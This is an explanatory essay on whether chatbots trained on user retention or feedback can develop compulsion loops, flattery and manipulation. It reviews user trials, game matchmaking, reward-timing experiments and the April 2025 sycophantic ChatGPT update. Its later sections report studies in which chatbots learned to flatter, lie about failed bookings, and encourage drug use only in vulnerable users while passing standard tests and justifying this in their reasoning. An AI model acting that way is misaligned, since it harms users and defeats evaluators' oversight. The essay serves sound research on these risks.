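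In the study's one measure of behaviour, participants could finish immediately at the end or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. But participants weren't significantly more likely overall to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, because surprisingly many said goodbye to the coldest version.

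The trial couldn't test loss of control because participants were paid for short, scheduled sessions and had no opportunity to keep talking late into the night. The trial provides good evidence that a warmer personality can make people want more AI companionship without improving their health, but not that warmth makes them use a chatbot against their will.

### Heavy use and time away

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and let them talk for longer if they wished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

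People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more likely to report problematic use, and they socialised less. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people talked, so heavy use might have made people lonely, or people who were lonelier that month might have talked more. The preregistered questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, were about the type of chatbot and conversation, so the results on heavy use are better treated as a hypothesis to test.

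On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused either change.

People used the engaging voice longest, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet its users scored slightly lower for emotional dependence and problematic use than text users who talked for the same length of time. If this result is right, the version people used most was not the one that made them most dependent. But this comparison is not fully randomized, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. The differences were also tiny, about a tenth of a point or less on a five-point scale.

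Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day. Most people seem to have done roughly what the researchers paid them to do and then stopped, which doesn't look like compulsion.

In a trial that ran from May to July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one and increased in-person social interaction, but it had no clear effect on emotional state. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey.

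About 84% of these users said they mainly used ChatGPT for productivity. Some of those who gave it up began asking family for recipes or colleagues for ideas, which suggests that a chatbot can replace some human contact because it is useful, without being compulsive. Of the people who completed the fourteen-day condition, 81% avoided AI throughout, but a browser extension blocked the main AI sites and they earned $80 for complying. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who were willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who felt unable to.

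People can also enjoy a chatbot that makes their other social interactions less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that frequently affirmed users' views. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred these chatbots because they felt understood. After three weeks of using them, people reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Asking them only whether they liked the chatbot would not have revealed this effect.

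### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their chatbot use as an addiction, and identified three types. In "Escapist Roleplay" (125 entries), people became absorbed in fictional worlds that they could extend forever. In "Pseudosocial Companion" (86), they became attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. In "Epistemic Rabbit Hole" (13), they got stuck in an endless search for answers. The remaining entries didn't give enough information to assign a type.

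The researchers attribute all three types to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which people can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. A slot machine, by contrast, keeps people waiting for a win. One person repeatedly deleted and reinstalled a chatbot app, and said that talking to the AI was the only thing that relieved their stress. This is closer to a rat jumping to avoid a shock than to a pigeon pecking for food, because the behavior brings relief from something unpleasant rather than a reward.

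Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 55% involved constant preoccupation with chatbots, 32% conflict with other parts of life, 23% failed attempts to cut down, and 19% distress when unable to use them. Some people reported dreaming that they had broken a streak of abstinence and waking up convinced that they had relapsed. The researchers searched specifically for people who said they were addicted, so these percentages don't measure how common addiction is among users in general.

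Critics object to calling this an addiction because there is too little evidence that chatbots seriously damage people's lives. Some of the Reddit entries describe neglected schoolwork and relationships, which partly answers this objection, but nobody checked these accounts or diagnosed the people who wrote them. Kirk and colleagues also note that a higher dose usually makes a drug more addictive, whereas their warmest chatbot put people off. They suggest that displacement, in which chatbots take time from healthier activities, may describe the average user better than addiction does.

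Another objection comes from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), which randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Replika had no clear overall effect on people's social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

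This is a useful warning against assuming companions are inherently addictive. But the trial measured habit by whether people kept using the product afterward, and people may have kept playing word games because the games were fun. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, unlike many people who later struggle to leave one.

The word "addiction" seems justified for someone who repeatedly fails to cut down and whose work, sleep or relationships suffer for months. It does not fit everyone who talks to a chatbot daily or would miss it. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Its researchers called one of the two groups with the most problematic use "Fulfilled Dependent Users", which suggests that dependence does not always feel bad.

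### What an outsider can measure

An outsider usually can't apply Hopson's test because it depends on the company's beliefs, which are in internal documents if anyone wrote them down. Regret is much easier to measure, since a researcher can ask users about it some weeks later. But people who feel understood by a flattering chatbot may not regret using it, even as their other relationships get worse.

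Researchers can also measure wanting and liking, but only with repeated surveys, and people may misreport what they want. Outsiders can't adjust the warmth of a commercial chatbot as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama, so they would struggle to show that a particular feature had caused any change.

Loss of control is the most practical test because researchers can check it against behaviour. They could ask users each morning how long they intend to spend with a chatbot, then compare the answers with usage records. If someone plans on 20 minutes a day but averages 90 for two months while trying to cut down, the records will show it without relying on the person's memory. Zhao and colleagues showed that collecting such records is feasible, since 326 of their participants shared their ChatGPT usage data. Participants who had taken the longer break said they were using AI less two weeks later,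 but the records showed no significant difference between the groups.

To identify compulsion, researchers would need to ask about lost sleep, missed work and neglected friends over several months, as well as whether people spent longer than they planned. If overrunning a plan were enough, the woman with the thriller would count as a compulsive reader. To learn whether a chatbot is unusually hard to put down, they could compare how far people overrun with it and how far the same people overrun with novels or word games.

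## Could a system trained on retention find these mechanics by itself?

Just as game designers arrived at random loot drops without Skinner's theory, training a chatbot on whether people come back might arrive at the same techniques without a designer choosing them. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. The training signal rises when people return.
2. The system's possible outputs include withholding, teasing and surprising.
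3. People react to these strongly enough for the effect to show through the noise.
4. Training can credit an act now for a return later.
5. Nothing else in training removes the behaviour.

If all five premises are true, training will tend to produce compulsion loops even if nobody at the company wants them. The system doesn't have to understand psychology or intend anything. But each premise is open to objections, and the fourth is the weakest for today's chatbots.

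### How well the premises hold up

Most developers train chatbots on ratings or on the user's next message rather than on return visits. But a company that releases only the versions with good retention is still selecting for return visits. Reinforcement learning has also raised retention in products simpler than chatbots. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues used it to decide when Twitter should send notifications, and retention improved in a live experiment.

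People also return to a chatbot because it is useful, so training on retention might simply make it more useful. But training favours whatever behaviour raises retention most easily from where the model starts, and a chatbot could become more helpful and more manipulative at the same time.

The second premise seems true at first. Language models learn from novels, love letters and sales pitches, so they can write a cliffhanger or an aloof reply. Systems that send notifications also routinely withhold them. Meta (2022) describes using machine learning to find highly active Instagram users, who would probably see new posts anyway, and sending them fewer notifications.

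However, training can reinforce only what a model produces. Suppose a chatbot omits its usual praise in 1% of replies. Single omissions will be common across millions of conversations. But if each omission is independent, five in a row will occur only once in ten billion attempts, so the training data will almost never show whether a burst of warmth afterwards brings people back.

A random reward schedule doesn't require any particular run of replies. A chatbot has to keep count to praise every tenth message, but it needs only the right probability to praise one message in ten at random. Cool replies will still often come in runs, because a chatbot playing a moody character may stay moody for a whole conversation.

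Whether the third premise holds depends on how many users a company has. Suppose 20% of users return the next day, and a teasing goodbye raises this to 21%. An A/B test would need about 25,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the goodbye added only a tenth of a percentage point, the test would need about 2.5 million in each group. A large chatbot company could run either test. Detecting such an effect during training is harder, though, because thousands of behaviors vary at once.

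Some reactions may be much stronger than this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The researchers controlled for how far into the conversation each message came. But romance may be a sign of a long conversation rather than a cause of it, since people rarely express romantic interest when they are about to stop chatting. Many of these users also used chatbots unusually heavily, and some exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

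The fourth premise requires a system to credit an act now for a return later, which is difficult even for much simpler systems. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a model built to predict, from one day's activity, which occasional Pinterest users would become more active and stay that way. About 4% did. Given one user who did and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The relationship between several shallow signs of interest and later activity also reversed once the researchers accounted for how much content each user had seen, so a system could easily credit the wrong thing.

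Developers can avoid the delay by training a reward model to predict from a single reply whether the user will return tomorrow. The model can then score each new reply immediately. This could work well for a teasing goodbye, which can bring the user back by itself. It works less well for a schedule of unpredictable praise, because holding back praise helps only if a pleasant surprise comes later. If cool replies in the training conversations weren't followed by such surprises, the reward model will give cool replies low scores, and the chatbot will never learn to hold back praise and surprise the user with it later.

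Other parts of training may also remove the behaviour, contrary to the fifth premise. A helpfulness score, for example, should be lower for a chatbot that holds back an answer. Developers usually also penalise a chatbot for drifting from its starting point, which limits the change but doesn't prevent it. With the standard form of this penalty, the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the odds of a behaviour by e^(a/β), where *a* is the number of points by which it outscores the alternative and β is the strength of the penalty. If a = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a habit that appeared in 1% of replies would appear in about 7%.

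Reviewers can easily miss a schedule because the pattern exists only across many replies, and a single reply without a compliment gives them nothing to object to. A training method that scores one reply at a time has the same difficulty, so the schedules that reviewers are least likely to catch are also among the hardest for a chatbot to learn.

### Wins for players about to quit

Matchmaking in competitive games shows what a retention optimiser does when rewards are scarce. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) studied one-on-one games from Electronic Arts (EA). They measured churn as the share of players who stopped playing for at least seven days after a match, and found that churn depended heavily on a player's last three results.

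| Previous two matches | Churn after winning the next | Churn after losing the next | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two losses | About 2.65% | 5.1% | 2.45 points |
| Two wins | 3.7% | 4.9% | 1.2 points |

A win is therefore associated with about twice as large a drop in churn for a player who has just lost two matches as for one who has just won two. Suppose these two play each other and don't draw. If the player on the losing streak wins, the two players' churn risks add up to 2.65 + 4.9 = 7.55%. If the other player wins, they add up to 3.7 + 5.1 = 8.8%. A company that wants to keep as many players as possible should prefer that the player on the losing streak wins.

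Chen and colleagues designed a matchmaker to act on such differences. For every possible pair of waiting players, it estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw, then uses a churn model to predict how likely each player is to stop playing after each result. It adds the two players' risks and chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total. The matchmaker can give a discouraged player an opponent she will probably beat, though it can't control who wins.

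Engineers would build this matchmaker and choose its goal, but none would have to write a rule to console players who keep losing. That rule would come from the data, which makes it a learned mechanic. It would feel to the player like a lucky win just when she was about to give up.

The researchers tested the matchmaker in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches, played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016. They drew pools of 100 to 500 players, paired them, and simulated the match results and who would play again within eight hours. In pools of 200 or more, the new system kept an average of 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill. In pools of 100 it kept 1.2% fewer, perhaps because there were too few opponents to choose from. Across all pool sizes, the average gain was about 0.3%.

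Chen and colleagues suggest that the 0.7% advantage would grow to 15% for people who play 20 matches within eight hours. The 15% figure is misleading, because only about half the simulated players continued after each match. At that rate, about two players in a million would play 20 matches.

The simulation used the same churn model to choose the pairings and to determine who stayed, so its results depend on the model being right about what makes people stop. But the model had learned only which results tended to come before people stopped. Players who win after two losses may be more skilled or more determined than those who lose a third time, and might have stayed even if they had lost again.

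Training on retention could also make a game fairer, as one live test suggests. In early 2024 Activision loosened skill matching for half the North American players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. Its *Matchmaking Series* (2024) reports that fewer of the bottom 90% of players by skill returned within 14 days, while more of the top 10% did. The test didn't cover EA's method, which chooses opponents to reduce churn. But it does suggest that fairer matches kept more people playing that game.

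According to Chen and colleagues' theory, fair matches should sometimes be the best way to keep players. If churn depends only on the latest result, matching equals in the hope of a draw is the best policy when two players who draw are less likely to leave, in total, than a winner and a loser, and the worst policy when they are more likely to leave. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* presents a newer model that accounts for differences in skill and players' dislike of losing. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) reports that this model also shows that matching equals isn't necessarily the most effective approach.

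Average churn rates can also hide opposite reactions to the same result. *Behavioral Market Design for Online Gaming Platforms* identified two types of players on an online chess site, those more likely to stop after a loss and those more likely to stop after a win. In an earlier version of the study, Avoyan and Khubulashvili described the second type as encouraged by failure and playing on until they win. They also estimated that matching players using this information could make them play significantly longer. For the second type, the obvious way to do this is to keep pairing them with opponents who are likely to beat them.

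In all these games, somebody has to lose. If EA could give everyone a win, perhaps by secretly matching them with weak bots, a system that looked one match ahead would always do so, because winning was associated with lower churn in both rows of the table. A system that looked further ahead might not, because players who had won after two losses churned less than players who had won three in a row. An occasional loss might therefore reduce churn overall by making later wins more effective. The published figures don't cover enough sequences to settle this, and they compare different people.

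### An adversary that times rewards

A laboratory experiment shows more directly that a trained system can learn when to reward people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) asked people to choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. Before each choice, a neural network set which squares would pay one cent. Its training signal rose whenever the person chose one particular square, the target.

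The network, which the researchers called an adversary, had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't simply put more rewards on the target. But people never saw the rewards it put on squares they didn't choose. The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards.

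In simulations, the adversary often began by rewarding the target every time. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the player didn't notice them. It also began rewarding the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later without much affecting the player's choices. If the player chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

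The adversary used a different strategy for players who tended to alternate. After choosing the other square and getting no reward, these players usually went back to the target. The adversary put a reward on the other square at that moment, so they missed it.

Nobody programmed these tactics, and they support the second and third premises fairly well. They also depended on human habits, since an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered the simulated humans to the target only 58% of the time. A chatbot would similarly need data from people, because no single schedule works on every kind of learner.

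The experiment is weaker evidence for the fourth premise. Dezfouli and colleagues considered it impractical to train the adversary directly on people, because people respond slowly and training takes too many attempts. They instead trained a second network to imitate 484 people who had done a similar task, and trained the adversary against that network. A chatbot's reward model usually predicts a reaction to one reply, which is much less than simulating a person through a hundred choices.

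Dezfouli and colleagues also tested longer-term planning with a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send any amount to the adversary. The researchers tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to send back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings over the whole game repaid generously at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. Each repayment reduced its earnings for that round, so training that counted only the current round would have taught it to keep everything from the start.

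When the adversary was instead trained to make the two players' total earnings more equal, it repaid more and people invested more as the game went on. The method was otherwise the same, so the training signal determined whether the adversary built trust to exploit it or to share the proceeds.

The best schedule need not be unpredictable. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a competition to steer people in essentially the same two-choice task. Their hand-designed algorithm rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before making rewards more frequent again. The pattern broke off if the person tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, a stronger bias than any rival algorithm produced.

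This schedule is more like a game's levels, which take longer and longer to complete, than a slot machine. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think the regularity itself attracted people, but they didn't test other explanations, such as a sense of control. The competition's organisers instead concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that schedules designed with quantitative models of choice were the most successful. Either way, a training process that searches for the most effective schedule could arrive at a predictable one.

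### Reminders that wear out

The language app Duolingo has many ready-written reminders and can send any of them at almost no cost, so its experience is a closer parallel to a chatbot's praise. Duolingo (2020) describes how its engineers replaced random selection of reminders with a bandit algorithm, which tries several options, tracks how often each succeeds and gradually favours the best. A reminder succeeded if the learner then completed a lesson, and the data Duolingo later released record whether this happened within two hours.

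Even this short delay made it hard to assign credit. Some reminders went only to learners with a streak at stake, many of whom would have practised anyway. The engineers had to compare each reminder with others sent to the same type of learner, or the algorithm would have overrated the reminders sent to committed learners.

They also found, from about 200 million reminders sent over roughly five weeks, that new messages worked better than ones a learner had recently seen. A conventional bandit algorithm treats each message's success rate as fixed, so it finds the best message and repeats it. The engineers therefore changed the algorithm to lower the score of any recently used message and let the score recover over time. They based the recovery on the forgetting curve that Duolingo uses to measure how well people remember words. Within weeks of the new algorithm's introduction, more learners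 were completing lessons more often.

So people designed the spacing of the messages, although the algorithm learned which messages worked. The original algorithm couldn't have learned to ration messages from any amount of data, because it had no way to represent a message becoming less effective with repetition. A chatbot can distinguish a first compliment from a tenth, because its input includes the conversation so far. But it can do this from one day to the next only if the product gives it a memory of earlier conversations.

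In *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021) studied a general form of this problem, in which an option's payoff drops after each use and recovers with rest. They proved performance guarantees for a method of choosing among such options. Finding the best schedule is harder. Shakkottai and co-authors note that a closely related problem is NP-hard even when the recovery rates are known, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. But a chatbot would only need a schedule that worked better than constant praise.

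### Why ration free praise?

EA's matchmaker has a limited supply of wins. Dezfouli and colleagues gave their adversary a fixed budget of rewards, because otherwise it could have rewarded the target every time and its task would have been trivial. A chatbot has no such limit and can praise every message, so it isn't obvious why it would ever withhold praise.

A toy model with illustrative numbers can show when a system trained on retention might find these mechanics by itself. Suppose a chatbot praises each message with probability p, and the user learns to expect praise at that rate. Praise adds u to her motivation to return, whether or not she expected it. It also gives her a pleasant surprise equal to the prediction error, 1 − p. When no praise comes, her disappointment is p. Pleasant surprises count fully, while disappointments are multiplied by λ.

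She gets praise with chance p and no praise with chance 1 − p, so the average payoff to the chatbot's training signal is

u·p + p·(1 − p) − λ·(1 − p)·p = u·p + (1 − λ)·p·(1 − p).

If the chatbot always praises her, p is 1, nothing surprises her and the payoff is u. Rationing does better only if u is less than 1 − λ, and the best chance of praise is then

p = ½ + u ÷ (2·(1 − λ)).

With u = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the payoff is highest when the chance of praise is 0.7. It is then 0.245, compared with 0.2 for constant praise. If u were 0.6, constant praise would be best, because its direct value would outweigh any gain from surprise.

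Rationing therefore works only if disappointments matter less than pleasant surprises. Loss aversion suggests they matter more. If disappointments count double, λ is 2 and any uncertainty about praise lowers the payoff. Kao's players also turned against a world in which most monsters were worth nothing. But a person may not notice a missing compliment the way she notices a monster that drops no points, in which case λ could be small.

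Even when rationing praise improves retention, the optimal rate of praise in the model is never below half, since u can't be negative if praise is worth anything in itself. The model therefore wouldn't explain a chatbot that withheld praise nine times out of ten.

Ordinary training might not find rationing even where rationing gives a higher payoff. Suppose the user currently expects praise 70% of the time, and developers compare two replies to her latest message. The reply with praise gives a payoff of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the reply without it gives −0.5 × 0.7 = −0.35. Praise scores higher, so training makes it more common. The user then comes to expect more praise, but it still scores higher in each new comparison, until the chatbot praises everything and the average payoff has fallen from 0.245 to 0.2.

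Each compliment makes later ones less surprising, but a comparison between two replies doesn't measure that effect. We should therefore expect training on users' reactions to produce constant flattery first, even if rationing compliments would bring more people back.

### How far ahead training looks

Habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition, can make rationing compliments worthwhile even without surprise. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a compliment is worth 0.2 immediately after another compliment, 0.5 after one plain reply and 0.7 after two. A compliment in every reply averages 0.2 per reply, one in every second reply averages 0.25, and one in every third averages about 0.23. Alternating is the best of the three, but only a system that takes account of later replies could learn to do it.

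In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ sets how much weight future rewards get. A reward one reply later is multiplied by γ, and a reward two replies later by γ². Suppose the chatbot has just complimented the user. If it also gives compliments in its next two replies, its total reward is 0.2 + 0.2γ. If it skips the first compliment and gives only the second, its total is 0.5γ. Waiting is better only if γ is more than two-thirds. Scoring each reply by itself is the same as setting γ to zero, so a chatbot trained that way would never learn to wait.

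Learning from return visits requires a much longer horizon. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a return 300 replies later would count for only about 5% of its full value. Developers could instead credit a whole conversation if the user comes back the next day. This removes the discount but spreads the credit over every reply, whether or not it helped bring the user back.

Simulated users could make training over long horizons much more practical. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned to be generous early and selfish later because it could play the whole game many times against a simulated person. A chatbot trained on weeks of simulated conversation could likewise learn to ration praise, but only if the simulated users tired of it as real people do.

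Habituation alone favours regular gaps between compliments. The surprise in the first model, or something like it, is also needed to explain why a chatbot would make those gaps unpredictable. An unpredictable, slot-machine schedule of praise therefore depends on more conditions than a regular one.

### Answers that end the conversation

A chatbot has a simpler reason to ration answers than to ration praise. A complete answer can end the conversation, so training on conversation length rewards the chatbot for holding something back. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) showed that this incentive exists even if the user is perfectly rational and has no taste for surprises.

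In one example, a person must choose between two actions with no idea which is better. She gains 1 if she is right, loses 1 if she is wrong, and loses 2 for each unit of time she waits. The best information for her is right 73% of the time and arrives after an average of 0.11 units, which leaves her with an average gain of 0.24 after subtracting the loss from waiting. A platform that wants her attention can instead offer information that arrives less often, after an average of 0.40 units, but is right 92% of the time. Her average gain falls to 0.02, but she still waits because guessing immediately would gain her nothing on average.

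The platform can go further, until the user gains nothing from using it. In practice, it would show mostly irrelevant material and occasionally a very informative item. From the outside, this looks much like a variable-ratio schedule, but the user isn't addicted or fooled, and she is right to keep waiting at every moment.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the platform knows exactly what the user wants and controls all the information she receives while she waits. A user who can ask a rival chatbot the same question has less reason to wait. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) studies an expert who benefits from a client's time, and finds that the expert reveals information faster when he doesn't know what the client already believes, although the client ends up less certain.

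The incentive also depends on what the company measures. If it trains on return visits, withholding an answer could backfire, because a person who gets a good answer today may bring another question tomorrow. But a reply that offers to reveal one more thing can be rewarded as soon as the user sends the next message if the company trains on conversation length. Training could reinforce this tactic using only the effect of each reply on the next message, so it is likely to appear long before any schedule of praise.

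## What chatbots trained on user reactions have learned

The published cases mostly fit this prediction. Chatbots trained on people's reactions have learned to flatter and sometimes to lie. They may also have learned hooks, which are endings that give the user a reason to send another message. None of these cases shows a chatbot learning to ration its rewards, but most couldn't have shown it, because the training signal reflected only the next message or two.

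### Longer conversations or more return visits

In 2023, Chai tested how choosing replies by predicted user reactions affects return visits. Its app offered chatbots that acted as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They ran on GPT-J, a language model that was small even then. Irvine and colleagues had fine-tuned it on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and a reward model selected which one to show.

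The researchers compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would leave the button for a different reply unpressed, and the third whether both would happen. For thirty days, the researchers tested each version and the plain chatbot on separate groups of at least 10,000 new users. The table shows changes relative to the plain chatbot.

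| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10% of people using the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would bring that to about 13%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the two larger gains may be the same size. The gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is harder to attribute to chance.

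The replies that kept people talking longest therefore did not bring the most people back. A company that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the version with the smallest gain in retention. Chai came close to doing this. It normally ran the thirty-day test only on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length, so a model with a gain of 3.6% would not have qualified.

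Users asked for new replies 8% to 9% less often with all three reward models, and the one trained to prevent these requests reduced them no more than the others. Its advantage in retention must have come from something other than fewer requests, perhaps from avoiding the replies that annoyed people most. This counts against the explanation that it did better because a request for a different reply is a fairly clear complaint, while another message is an ambiguous sign.

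Chai's experiments with star ratings give some support to this idea. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three out of four stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. This fits poorly with the idea that people return to chatbots as they return to slot machines, because most plays on a slot machine disappoint. The button for another reply is the part of Chai's app that most resembles a slot machine, and retention rose in the versions where people pressed it less. The replies were presumably also better in those versions, so the button may still help bring people back.

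Even the version that raised retention by 30% couldn't have learned to space out rewards over several days. Its labels depended on what the user did in the next message or two, so a cool reply on Monday couldn't get a higher label for making a warm one on Tuesday more exciting. Chai's later reward models also read just the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or roughly 200 words, which usually didn't show how much praise the user had received the day before.

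Picking from four replies also limits how far a chatbot's behaviour can change. Suppose 1% of its replies contain a teasing remark. The chance that at least one of the four contains one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Even if the reward model always scored a teasing reply highest, teasing would become only about four times as common.

Irvine and colleagues didn't describe what the preferred replies were like. They may have been more flattering, more flirtatious, or simply more coherent, which would have been a real improvement for such a small model. Users don't seem to have tired of them quickly, because the advantage in retention kept growing through the month, though at a slowing rate. The company published the conversations and labels, so other researchers could look for flattery and hooks in them.

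Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million replies. A company with a hundred times as many users might get a much stronger effect from the same simple method.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Chai had real users but didn't report what its reward models scored highly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, could read everything their chatbot learned to write, but its users were simulated.

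The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, other language models played users who chatted with it and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. This method doesn't require comparing two replies to the same message, so it suits the feedback that companies collect for free. The updated chatbot then talked to more simulated users, and the cycle repeated until its ratings stopped rising.

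The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What simulated users approved of | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them |
| Booking a trip with a tool that always failed | Not hearing about the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or put them off the trip |
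| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The conversation after a choice that turned out pleasantly | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot mostly behaved well, although it already tended to agree with people about politics and sometimes gave bad advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

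It seems unrealistic that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the training with mostly sensible users and a small minority who would reward harmful replies. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background information and encourage them to take drugs, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

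A reviewer who read 100 random conversations with such a chatbot would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. This matters for compulsion loops because, as with loot boxes, the people most affected may be a small minority. If a tactic worked only on people who already struggle to stop, training could in principle teach a chatbot to use it only on them.

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this did little even when those examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched to another form of manipulation. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by asking if they were sure they wanted to visit New York in this weather.

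The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored exactly the same. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but much of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting remained, so a company relying on these tests could have wrongly concluded that its remedy had worked.

The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When Williams and colleagues had it reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so an evaluator looking for an admission of bad motives would rarely have found one. Written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces a reply, so these justifications aren't proof of what the model was actually trying to do.

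The main objection to the study is that the researchers set up its simulated users to give harmful replies good ratings. Williams and colleagues respond that only a few real people need to react this way. Many people like being told they are right, and users can't mark a reply down for a lie they haven't noticed. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback had similar effects with real people, though with less at stake.

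This reply makes it plausible that the necessary feedback exists. It doesn't show that a chatbot could find that feedback as easily with real users, who react less consistently than simulated ones and don't come with a neat description of their character. The study is better evidence about the strength of safety training, since a model trained to refuse these requests stopped refusing within a few rounds once ratings favoured complying.

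The chatbot learned flattery, deception and selective encouragement, but it couldn't learn a reward schedule because each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with the short version. They attribute this to the training method, so the result is weak evidence about what a better method would produce over more steps.

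### The flattering ChatGPT update

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the best-documented case involving real users. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, then the default model, and tried out the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that staff called the winning version HH.

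OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. When a user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI, the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

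The flattery got through OpenAI's tests because they mostly measured other things. The safety tests concentrated on the harm a malicious user could do, and the chatbot generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. An A/B test that measures whether people like a chatbot is a poor way to catch flattery, because people tend to like a chatbot that flatters them.

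OpenAI believed that the update's new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make flattery worse. In the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

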